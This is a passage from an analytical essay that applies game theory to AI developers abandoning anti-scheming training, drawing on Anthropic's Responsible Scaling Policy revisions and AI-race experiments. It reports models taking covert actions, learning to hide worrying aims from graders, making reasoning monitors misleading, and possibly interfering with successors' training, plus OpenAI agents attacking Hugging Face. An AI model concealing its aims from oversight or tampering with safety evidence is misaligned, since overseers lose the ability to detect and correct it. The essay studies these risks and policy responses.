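The effects of good training can also last. After the long course of coding exercises, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%, far below the original 8.7%, although it cited the rules less often. So a developer that keeps a practice through most of training and drops it briefly near the end might lose little. The timing of a retaliation could matter as much as its length, though exposing a model's reasoning may differ from other lapses in this respect. Redwood thought an earlier error at Anthropic might have influenced behaviour even though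 it affected less than 0.01% of samples, because it fell near the end of training.

Losing evidence is harder to reverse. If grading teaches a model to stop mentioning a worrying aim, A may never learn that there was anything to investigate. A might then keep using the same methods, give the model wider access and base its safety case on tests that the model passed for the wrong reasons.

The model may also affect its successors. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, and Redwood is moderately concerned that this will make flaws difficult to remove from later generations. A new model that starts from examples of an older model's reasoning could inherit the older model's omissions, though it is unclear how much this matters in practice. Hobbhahn is more concerned that AI companies plan to hand much of their alignment research to AI systems. If they do, a model from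 the retaliatory run might help decide how A trains and checks the next one. The rival's return to compliance after six months would not remove any flaws already passed on to A's later models.

### Why informed developers could disagree

For models like those in the 2025 study, the evidence suggests that dropping anti-scheming training makes covert behaviour much more common in tests, but the harm to the developer is probably modest. OpenAI said at the time that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin scheming in a significantly harmful way. Models have since become capable of far more damage. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The risk a developer faces from its own models has therefore probably grown, but nobody has measured how much these practices would reduce it.

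Small disagreements about probabilities could change A's decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious incident would cost A $10 billion. If dropping the practice adds a one in a thousand chance of such an incident, A's own risk is $10 million, which it might accept to keep a few large customers. If it adds a one in fifty chance, A's own risk is $200 million. A cannot tell from the existing tests which figure is closer. Redwood's 3% does not settle it either, because it was the chance that a model had learned to hide something, not the chance that what it hid would lead to an incident.

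Developers may also rely on different safeguards. OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning throughout training and internal use, so it would lose part of a defence it already uses if that reasoning became misleading. Redwood noted that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it assessed risk. If A resembled OpenAI and B resembled Anthropic, they could agree on every experiment and still assign very different values to own risk.

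They could even disagree about whether the practice makes a model safer at all. Korbak and colleagues thought it possible that grading the reasoning would improve alignment. A developer that was sure this gain outweighed the loss of monitorability would conclude that dropping the practice made its own models no riskier, or even safer. It would see B's defection as a sensible safety decision that was also profitable. That belief would suit B's interests, but the research does not rule it out.

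Better evidence may come from Apollo, which OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let place six people inside the company for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developer's intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. The reports may also become outdated quickly, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to become less reliable, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

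## When would a developer carry out the threat?

Until the evidence improves, A and B must each guess how dangerous it is to drop the practice. A two-player game can show which guesses would lead A to retaliate, and whether B would mind. Its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

### A single round

A and B each choose whether to keep the practice or drop it. If both keep it, each scores 0. This is a baseline, not zero profit, so a developer that scores −8 is 8 worse off than under a working agreement. The other scores combine the four quantities A had to weigh: the safety cost (c), the competitive shift (m), own risk (h) and shared risk (e).

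- A developer that drops the practice alone saves c, takes m from its rival and bears h. It scores c + m − h.
- A developer that keeps the practice alone loses m and bears e. It scores −m − e.
- If both drop the practice, neither takes business from the other. Each saves c and bears the risk from its own models and from its rival's, so it scores c − h − e.

B gains by defecting if c + m > h. Once B has defected, A scores −m − e if it keeps the practice and c − h − e if it retaliates. The shared risk, e, is in both scores, so it doesn't affect A's choice. A does better by retaliating if c − h > −m, which rearranges to c + m > h, the same condition under which B gains by defecting.

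A developer therefore gains from retaliating under exactly the same condition as it gains from defecting. If A and B are identical, A's threat is credible whenever B would gain by defecting, and own risk large enough to stop A from retaliating would also stop B from defecting. The conditions match because dropping the practice improves a developer's competitive position by m, whether it gains an advantage by defecting or removes a disadvantage by retaliating.

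Suppose that c is 2, m is 3 and e is 5. The scores then depend on own risk as follows.

| Own risk (h) | Drops it alone | Keeps it alone | Both drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −8 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | −8 | −7 |
| 6 | −1 | −8 | −9 |

If the risk each side creates for itself is set to 0, the game resembles arms control. B gains 5 by cheating, and A reduces its loss from 8 to 3 by responding. Setting this risk to 0 is a simplification, since extra missiles also carry some danger for the state that builds them.

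When A's own risk is 4, A gains much less from retaliating, since its score rises only from −8 to −7. But retaliation still lowers B's score by 8, as before, because B loses the business it took from A (3) and is exposed to A's riskier models (5).

If each developer's own risk from defecting is 6, B would lose 1 by defecting, and A would lose a further 1 by retaliating. A therefore has no incentive to carry out its threat, but it doesn't need the threat because B already has a reason not to defect.

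### Patience

Even a credible threat to retaliate can deter B from dropping the practice only if there are later rounds and B cares about them. With own risk at 0 or 4, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by dropping the practice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept it.

In economics, a player's discount factor, written δ, is the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 values a gain of 10 in the next round as much as a gain of 9 now. The factor should also reflect the chance that there will be a next round, so a developer that expects the race to end soon will have a low one.

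The simplest repeated threat is permanent retaliation, often called a grim trigger. Both developers keep the practice until one defects, and then both drop it for good. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the economist James Friedman with showing that players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation this way. If B defects, it gains c + m − h at once and then loses h + e − c in every later round. All the later rounds together have a weight of δ/(1 − δ), so B keeps the practice if

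c + m − h ≤ (h + e − c) × δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (c + m − h)/(m + e).

B's discount factor has to be at least 5/8 if its own risk is 0, but only 1/8 if its own risk is 4. Own risk lowers the threshold because it makes defecting less profitable and makes it worse for B when both developers then drop their safety practices. A developer that is partly afraid of its own models is therefore much easier to hold to an agreement than a state that is not afraid of its own missiles.

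This matters most when defections are hard to detect, because a round in this game lasts as long as B can profit before A responds. Suppose B's discount factor is 0.9 per quarter. If A discovers the defection after four quarters, B's discount factor for the round is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, just above the 5/8 required for the threat to work with no own risk. After five quarters it is 0.59, and the threat would fail. With own risk at 4, B would still do better to keep the practice even if A took almost five years to find out.

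A threat of permanent retaliation must be one that A would carry out. Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect if no player could gain by changing its own strategy alone, at any point the game could reach. This includes points nobody expects to reach, such as the aftermath of a defection that the threat is meant to prevent. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965 to rule out plans that rely on players acting against their own interests at such points, and he gave it its present name in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*.

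Permanent retaliation between identical developers meets this condition when own risk is 4. If each expects the other to drop the practice from now on, each scores −7 by dropping it too and −8 by keeping it. When own risk is 6, the condition fails because each would score −9 by dropping the practice and −8 by keeping it.

Permanent retaliation, known as a grim trigger, would also have ended the agreement for ever after an accident like Anthropic's. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, note that other economists have criticised this strategy as inefficient and fragile when players make random errors.

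### When the developers disagree about the danger

If A and B estimate their own risk differently, defecting can benefit B even when retaliating would not benefit A. Suppose B puts its own risk at 1 and A puts its own at 6, with everything else unchanged. B gains 4 by defecting (2 + 3 − 1). A then scores −8 if it keeps the practice and −9 if it retaliates (2 − 6 − 5). A now needs a threat to deter B, but it would not carry this one out in a single round.

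B may find this easy to predict, because a developer that warns the public about scheming and publishes research on how dangerous its own models could become also signals to rivals that it is unlikely to retaliate in kind. Doubt about A's real view might still restrain B a little. Suppose B has a discount factor of 0.9 and thinks A will either tolerate the defection forever or retaliate forever. B would gain 40 if A tolerated it (4 in every round) and lose 32 if A retaliated (a gain of 4, then a loss of 4 in every later round). B would therefore keep the practice only if it thought A was more than about 56% likely to retaliate, which is a high probability to assign to retaliation by a developer that seems afraid of its own models.

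In this example, B puts shared risk at 5, so it still thinks A would seriously harm it by dropping the practice. This is coherent if B trusts its own safeguards and distrusts A's. But B may expect little harm from its own models because it thinks scheming is unlikely in any developer's models, in which case it would put shared risk low as well.

If B puts shared risk at 0, it expects a score of 1 when both developers drop the practice (2 − 1 − 0) and 0 when both keep it. A's retaliation would take back the 3 that B had won from A, but B would still be better off than if it had never defected, so the threat cannot deter B, however patient it is.

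Retaliation in kind can deter B only if B thinks the agreement is worth having, meaning that own risk and shared risk together exceed the safety cost. The threat can restrain a developer that values the practice but would like only its rival to follow it. It won't deter a developer that thinks the practice is a waste of money, which might have joined the agreement to please a regulator or changed its mind since joining.

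These numbers are extreme, but smaller differences also seem to make cooperation harder. Parilina and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs. Inequality reduced cooperation when the players moved at the same time. In repeated games with a fixed end, players with lower payoffs sometimes defected to reduce the unfairness, and players with higher payoffs sometimes let them. The participants could at least see each other's payoffs, while A and B would be arguing about theirs.

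### A short retaliation might still pay

If developer A's own risk is 6, it would be foolish to retaliate in a single round, but it might retaliate in a longer game if doing so brought B back into compliance. A would then weigh a short period of extra danger against a long period in which B profits from its defection.

Suppose A's policy is to answer a defection by dropping the practice for two rounds, after which both developers return to it. B still puts its own risk at 1 and shared risk at 5, so it gains 4 by defecting and then scores −4 in each of the two rounds (2 − 1 − 5). The policy deters B if

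4 − 4δ − 4δ² ≤ 0,

which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.62.

A scores −9 in each round of retaliation and 0 afterwards, a total of −9 − 9δ. If it tolerated the defection for ever it would score −8 in every round, a total of −8/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that A prefers to retaliate if

9(1 − δ²) < 8,

which holds if its discount factor exceeds 1/3. At a discount factor of 0.9 the difference is very large. Two rounds of retaliation cost A about 17, and permanent toleration costs it 80.

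This works only if the retaliation ends. If A retaliated permanently, it would score −9 in every round instead of −8, and no amount of patience would make that worthwhile. A needs a punishment long enough to deter B but short enough for A to endure. If B's discount factor were 0.55, the shortest punishment that would deter it is three rounds. A would carry out that punishment only if its own discount factor were above about 0.48.

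But A might always prefer to start retaliating next round. Waiting gives it −8 today instead of −9, and if it reasons the same way in every round, it never retaliates. Fudenberg and Maskin describe the usual solution, which is to threaten the punisher too. Here, the two developers could agree to restart the two rounds whenever A fails to retaliate. A would gain 1 today by delaying, but it would also delay the return to compliance. The calculation is the same as before, so A retaliates if its discount factor exceeds 1/3.

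So far we have assumed that retaliation is certain to succeed, but the United States had no such certainty after it exceeded the SALT II limits or left the INF Treaty. Suppose that B returns to compliance with probability r, and that A gives up and tolerates the defection if B does not. For retaliation to be worthwhile, A's discount factor then has to exceed 1/√(1 + 8r). This threshold is about 0.45 if success is as likely as failure, and about 0.71 if the chance of success is only one in eight. A patient developer might reasonably retaliate even if it expected to fail, because success would save it 8 in every later round.

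This is the best reason to take A's threat seriously even when A is afraid of its own models, but it depends on B valuing the agreement. If B puts shared risk at 0, it benefits from the two rounds of retaliation, scoring 1 in each, and has no reason to return to the agreement.

### Would both sides rather forgive?

Even a patient A might not retaliate if B offers it a better deal. Suppose B defects, then apologises before A has changed anything and proposes that both developers carry on with the practice. A can retaliate for two rounds and lose 9 in each, or it can accept the apology and lose nothing further. B would also rather avoid the two rounds of retaliation. If both expect to make this deal, the threat does little to deter B from defecting.

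Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that subgame perfection ensures that no player would want to abandon a punishment alone, but not that the players wouldn't want to abandon it together. They find a grim trigger inconsistent when players can talk to each other, because if both believe that cooperation is possible, a single act of cheating gives them no reason to give up cooperation permanently.

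They therefore propose a stricter condition, weak renegotiation-proofness. A plan for playing the game meets this condition if it never has the players continue in a way that leaves both worse off than another continuation in the same plan would. Punishing B with two rounds of mutual dropping fails the condition, because A and B would both rather behave as if B had never defected.

*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that cooperation can survive under this kind of condition in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, contrary to an earlier conjecture by Farrell. Patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that is better for each of them than the worst the other could inflict, using punishments that always benefit the punisher. The offender goes back to cooperating while the victim defects against it, and the victim has no reason to forgive early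 because it gains from the punishment.

Identical developers with an own risk of 4 could use this method. After defecting, B would go back to hiding its models' reasoning from its graders, and for one round A would let its own graders read its models' reasoning. A would score 1 and B would score −8. B would accept this penance if refusing meant restarting it in the next round. This deters B if its discount factor is at least 1/8, so B needs no more patience than it would under permanent retaliation. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's general proofs and repairs it with slightly stricter conditions, but the calculations for this example don't rely on that proof.

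Penance no longer works if A puts its own risk at 6, because A would score −1 by dropping the practice while B kept it. The best score A can get in any circumstances is 0, so any punishment that involves dropping the practice leaves A worse off than forgiving B. B prefers forgiveness too, so the agreement fails Farrell and Maskin's condition however patient the developers are. A would lose only 1 by punishing B through penance, compared with 9 in a round when both drop the practice, but A already has what it wanted once B has returned to compliance.

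Farrell and Maskin's condition may be too strict for real companies. It assumes that the developers can reach a new understanding immediately and that their old agreement then has no force. As Farrell and Maskin acknowledge, other economists have studied games in which the original agreement survives as a social norm that either player can invoke later, and in some of these games painful punishments remain credible. If A has other rivals watching, it might also retaliate against B to discourage them. Farrell and Maskin studied only two players and doubted that their concepts suited more. A might also refuse an apology from a developer that had deceived it for months, even if accepting would be profitable.

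Still, the temptation to forgive should be stronger among AI developers than in a typical prisoner's dilemma. If A accepted B's apology, it would not have to deliberately train a model it considers dangerous. A's safety researchers would presumably argue for accepting, and B would know that.

### Harm that outlasts the retaliation

The case for a short retaliation also depends on A's score returning to 0 after the two rounds. If the retaliation instead leaves lasting flaws in A's models that lower its score by k in every later round, A prefers retaliation to permanent toleration only if (9 − k)δ² is greater than 1. With no lasting harm, A's discount factor must exceed 1/3, as found earlier. If the flaws lower A's score by 5 per round, the discount factor must exceed 1/2. If they lower it by 8 per round, A won't prefer retaliation however patient it is, because it would do worse during the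 two rounds of retaliation and then score the same as if it had tolerated the defection.

The risk of a disaster that ends the game can deter even a patient developer from retaliating. Normally, the more patient A is, the more willing it is to retaliate, because it gives more weight to the rounds after B has returned to compliance. But if A's own model might destroy the company, a patient A also has more to lose. Suppose that staying in business is worth 100 to A in each round, and that every round of retaliation adds a 2% chance of ruin on top of the losses already counted. A would then retaliate only if its discount factor exceeded about 0.54, instead of 1/3. If the chance of ruin were 5%, A would survive both rounds of retaliation with a probability of about 90%. It would give up an average of nearly 10 in every later round to avoid losing 8, so it would not retaliate however patient it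 was.

B's models might also ruin A, which gives A a reason to carry out the threat. If A tolerates B's defection, it accepts that risk in every round for as long as B continues. At 1% per round, A's chance of lasting twenty rounds falls to about 82%. A brief retaliation that made B stop defecting might then be worth even a serious risk from A's own models. But A would have to be fairly confident that retaliation would work. If it failed, A would face both risks while retaliating, and the risk from B's models would remain afterwards.

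### When the parts of the model don't simply add up

The result for identical developers depends on two assumptions that could easily be false: that retaliation recovers the whole competitive shift, and that A's own risk is the same whether or not B has dropped the practice.

A might recover much less than it lost, because customers who have moved to B may stay there and B may have used the extra revenue to get further ahead. Suppose own risk is 4 and retaliation wins back only 1 of the 3 that A lost. B still gains 1 by defecting. A now scores −9 if it retaliates (2 − 4 − 5 − 2) and −8 if it does not. A's threat is therefore no longer credible when A needs it, even though the developers are identical and agree about every risk.

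*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race over many rounds to develop a dominant AI system. A team that skips safety precautions moves faster but may lose everything it has gained in a disaster. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. When unsafe teams move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, self-interest is enough to make safety prevail if the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, everyone does better without precautions. In between, all the teams would be better off if all were safe, but most end up unsafe.

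Han and colleagues then added a strategy that starts out safe and afterwards copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. This strategy is close to a conditional commitment, and it did not make safe behaviour any more common. A team that waits for its rival to skip safety measures before doing the same is already behind, and in this model the leader takes the whole prize. Staying safe and accepting a loss to slow the unsafe rival down worked better, at least where the teams faced a dilemma. The model leaves out shared risk, because a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. The winner-takes-all prize is also a strong assumption for a market in which several developers currently sell competing AI models.

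The risks might compound, because if both developers' models scheme, they might cooperate with each other, or a second incident might occur while everyone was still dealing with the first. Suppose A's own risk is 4 when B keeps the practice but 7 when B has dropped it. Again B gains 1 by defecting, but A would score −10 by retaliating (2 − 7 − 5) and −8 by staying safe. The game now resembles chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Whichever developer drops the practice first can expect its rival to keep it.

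The risks might also overlap. If B's models have turned the public against AI, or made some kind of attack possible, A's models may add little further harm. Suppose that A's own risk is 6 when B keeps the practice but only 4 when B has dropped it. B would lose 1 by dropping the practice first, so A doesn't need to deter it. But if A came to believe that B had dropped it, A would do better to retaliate (−7) than to stay safe (−8), and B would then have the same reason to follow. Each developer would prefer that both kept the practice, but a false rumour about a rival's training could make both drop it, and neither would then gain by resuming the practice alone.

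## Do developers lower their safeguards when rivals do?

A developer that drops a safety practice after its rival does may be trying to punish the rival, or it may just not want to keep a burden that the rival no longer has. Similarly, a shopkeeper who cuts her prices after the shop opposite does might hope to end a price war, but she is more likely trying to keep her customers.

In a single round of the game, A drops a safety practice if that leaves it better off, and B loses the same amount whether A meant to punish B or to save money. Over many rounds, the two motives lead to different behaviour. A developer that wants to punish its rival should announce the threat beforehand, say what would trigger it, and stop punishing once the rival complies. It might accept extra danger for a round or two to bring the rival back into compliance. A developer that only wants to save money has no reason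 to do any of this. It will drop whatever has become too expensive, even if its rival never promised anything, and keep any practice whose protection is still worth more to it than the practice costs.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows in unusual detail how one company has thought about careless rivals. Anthropic first published the policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the AI governance institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

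### From an emergency exception to a marginal-risk clause

In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example, which Williams and Freund quote, was a "clearly bad actor" whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI would help to stop. Loosening restrictions in that case is closer to rearming than to punishment or saving money, because Anthropic would have used its own models to offset the danger from someone else's.

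Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards. The exception no longer required the other developer to be malicious or a catastrophe to be near. This was a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival without them already poses a similar danger.

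The clause doesn't look much like a threat. Any developer could trigger it, including one that had never promised Anthropic anything. Anthropic planned to deal with the danger from such a developer by investing heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. It apparently did not expect lowering its own safeguards to pressure anyone.

Anthropic put this exception in a footnote. In the opening summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took the commitment to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. They say Anthropic could have used the exception, but mention no occasion on which it did.

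### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops the company's implied promise to pause and separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing its models, and says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation unilaterally.

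Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to make its models safer while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It weakened its promises because of what it expected rivals to do, and did not accuse any of them of having done it.

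Anthropic had other reasons for the change that had little to do with rivals. In its announcement, it said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models. A RAND report on protecting models from theft had described the security needed against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

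A company that finds it can't keep its promises would want to change them even if its rivals were behaving well. As with Reagan and SALT II, outsiders can't easily tell how much others' conduct explains the decision.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 also contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined at the time as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

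- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own models if it has to.
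- If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce one itself at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay anything.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and might weaken them if competitors had nothing similar. Now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

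Under A and B's original agreement, A keeps its graders away from its models' reasoning until it learns that B has stopped doing so, which lets B benefit from defecting in secret. If the condition were reversed, and A waited for strong evidence that B was following the practice before adopting it, B would gain nothing by hiding its training methods. But the agreement might never begin, because B would have to let a competitor see how it trains its models. With more than two developers, A would be released if even one of the others couldn't or wouldn't provide the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

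Failing to adopt a safeguard may also be easier than dropping one. If A retaliates by abandoning a practice, someone at A has to decide to train a model in a way that A's own researchers consider more dangerous. Nobody has to make that decision when A fails to adopt a stronger practice, although the model may be just as risky.

The promise to match a better safeguard applies the same idea in the other direction. A developer that introduces a burdensome practice first has less to fear from competition if its rivals soon adopt it too. Amodei calls this imitation a "Race to the Top", and describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is a chief executive with a strategy to defend, but his account fits one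 part of the record. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. However, publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a useful training method, and is easier for competitors to see.

### Later versions, and a threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without changing the three promises. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and called the addition a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company would strongly consider pausing even in cases that the promises do not cover.

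By November those cases had become less hypothetical. Anthropic currently defines AI as "highly capable" if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it has dramatically accelerated AI progress, which roughly means doubling its pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

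The two promises about highly capable models may therefore soon be tested, but quite possibly neither will require Anthropic to do anything. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close behind. It would also struggle to show that every close competitor had contained the risk. Even so, it has postponed training its next model. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that it is considering another change to the policy.

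### A retreat, or an admission?

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists version 3.0 among the decisions that make him doubt what kind of company it is. In the list, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces, Calvin describes the new policy as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied with his own list, including the delay of the Mythos model, aggressive filtering of biological questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices came at substantial cost. They suggest that Anthropic will sometimes bear a cost that its rivals do not, although none of them concerns how it trains its models to avoid scheming.

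Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first, because they concluded that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that a company that deploys a dangerous model after promising not to can expect a scandal, and perhaps regulation, but one that publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and explaining why it is going ahead will probably attract less attention.

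Williams and Freund came to accept the change partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because of the old exception. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little to the existing danger, even if they added a lot. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic could have been honest about its limits and still promised more. They suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would not have depended on anyone else.

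Their worry about other companies is closer to A and B's problem. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. A developer that did so would be copying a rival's weaker safeguards even though the rival had done nothing to harm it.

There is little sign that Anthropic lowered the safeguards it was already using. Williams and Freund found that the rewrite left them in place. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has since finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. This is the company's own account, and it shows that at least one safeguard improved after Anthropic weakened its promises. But the work concerns misuse, so it is poor evidence about training against scheming.

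### Why the reasoning fits misuse better than scheming

Version 3.0 replaced the old exception with a procedure. Anthropic may still defend a decision to go ahead by arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which it calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report explaining the decision. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors.

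The word "unavoidably" shows how marginal risk analysis differs from punishment. A developer that punishes a rival assumes the rival's conduct can change, whereas a developer analyzing marginal risk takes that conduct as given and considers what difference its own precautions still make.

Safeguards against misuse may make much less difference once a rival has none. Suppose 100 people ask A's model for help with a weapon, and A's filters stop 90 of them. If no other model is as good, the filters keep all 90 from getting that help. But if B offers an equally capable model without filters, and 80 of the 90 switch to it, A's filters keep only 10 from getting that help. The filters still cost A as much as before and annoy just as many innocent customers. A still has some reason to keep them, since B might later add filters or ban people who misuse its model, but that reason is weaker than before.

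A model's hidden aim does not move to another company's product in this way. In the near term, Anthropic expects the danger from misaligned models to be greatest inside the major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. If B's model does this at B, A's model is no safer, so A's anti-scheming practice still prevents as much harm at A as before. In the game, A's own risk therefore stays the same after B defects, whereas the corresponding risk for a misuse safeguard would fall.

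Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis covers both kinds of danger. But in the part of its policy on what it plans to do regardless of competitors, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting the industry-wide standard for misaligned models, though it can't guarantee this. It says nothing similar about the stricter standard for novel chemical and biological weapons. The pattern isn't perfect, because Anthropic also expects to meet the standard for more ordinary chemical and biological weapons, where its protections are already strong.

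A might also follow B because the customers it loses will use B's riskier model. Suppose there are 100 customers, half with each developer, and that each creates 1 unit of risk by using a model trained with the practice and 3 by using one trained without it. While both developers keep the practice, total risk is 100. If B drops it and takes 20 of A's customers, 30 customers use the safer model and 70 the riskier one, and the total rises to 240. If A then drops the practice and wins its customers back, the total rises further, to 300.

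A would therefore have made things worse by following, even though it was losing customers to a more dangerous model. Even if A lost every customer, the total would be no higher than 300. Following would be justified only if A did something useful with the business it kept, such as safety research that its rivals also adopted. Anthropic uses this argument to justify staying competitive. The argument may be right, but any developer would find it convenient to believe.

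### An experiment with pairs of players

Companies write safety policies knowing that customers, regulators and competitors will read them, so the policies may not show how the companies would act. Experiments avoid this problem, though they usually involve individuals with much less at stake.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company racing to develop a technology. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied shared it.

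Unsafe development also earned more points in every round. Against a safe opponent it earned 2.4 points instead of 1, and against an unsafe opponent 2 instead of 0.6. But it risked a setback at the end that would erase everything the player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 90% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 45% chance.

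The researchers' main predictions, registered in advance, failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. (They added the 10% group later.) They also expected general attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, to predict who would play unsafely, but these attitudes did not.

In a further exploratory analysis, they found that the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. The coefficients were 0.64 and 0.61 in the two most detailed versions of the analysis, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. At least for a player who had just played safely and was level in the race, the odds of playing unsafely were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent. For such a player, a 50% chance of an unsafe choice would rise to about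 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, players who were ahead were less likely to play unsafely next, but the effect was barely significant in one of the two versions and not significant in the other.

Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn against reading them as causal. A player's earlier choices may have influenced both the opponent's last move and the player's next one. The rules also made it easy to copy an unsafe opponent, because only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. Someone who was behind and expected to stay there could earn an extra 1.4 points per round from unsafe play at no risk. A trailing AI developer lacks this protection, because its models can scheme even if they are not the best on the market.

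The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe behaviour when copying benefits them, but it doesn't show that they would do so at a loss. It also left out shared risk, since a setback harmed only the player who suffered it.

The researchers also built a model in which players tend to imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10%, the most successful strategy was to play unsafely throughout. At 90%, it was to start safely and then copy the opponent, which keeps both players safe if both do it. At 60%, it was to start unsafely and then copy, and two players who do this never become safe. So copying supported safety only when unsafe play was very dangerous to the player who chose it. In Han and colleagues' earlier race model, copying did not make safe behaviour more common. The new model matched the participants best when its simulated players behaved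 with a lot of randomness, so it is only a rough guide to what the participants were thinking.

### Would B be afraid of it?

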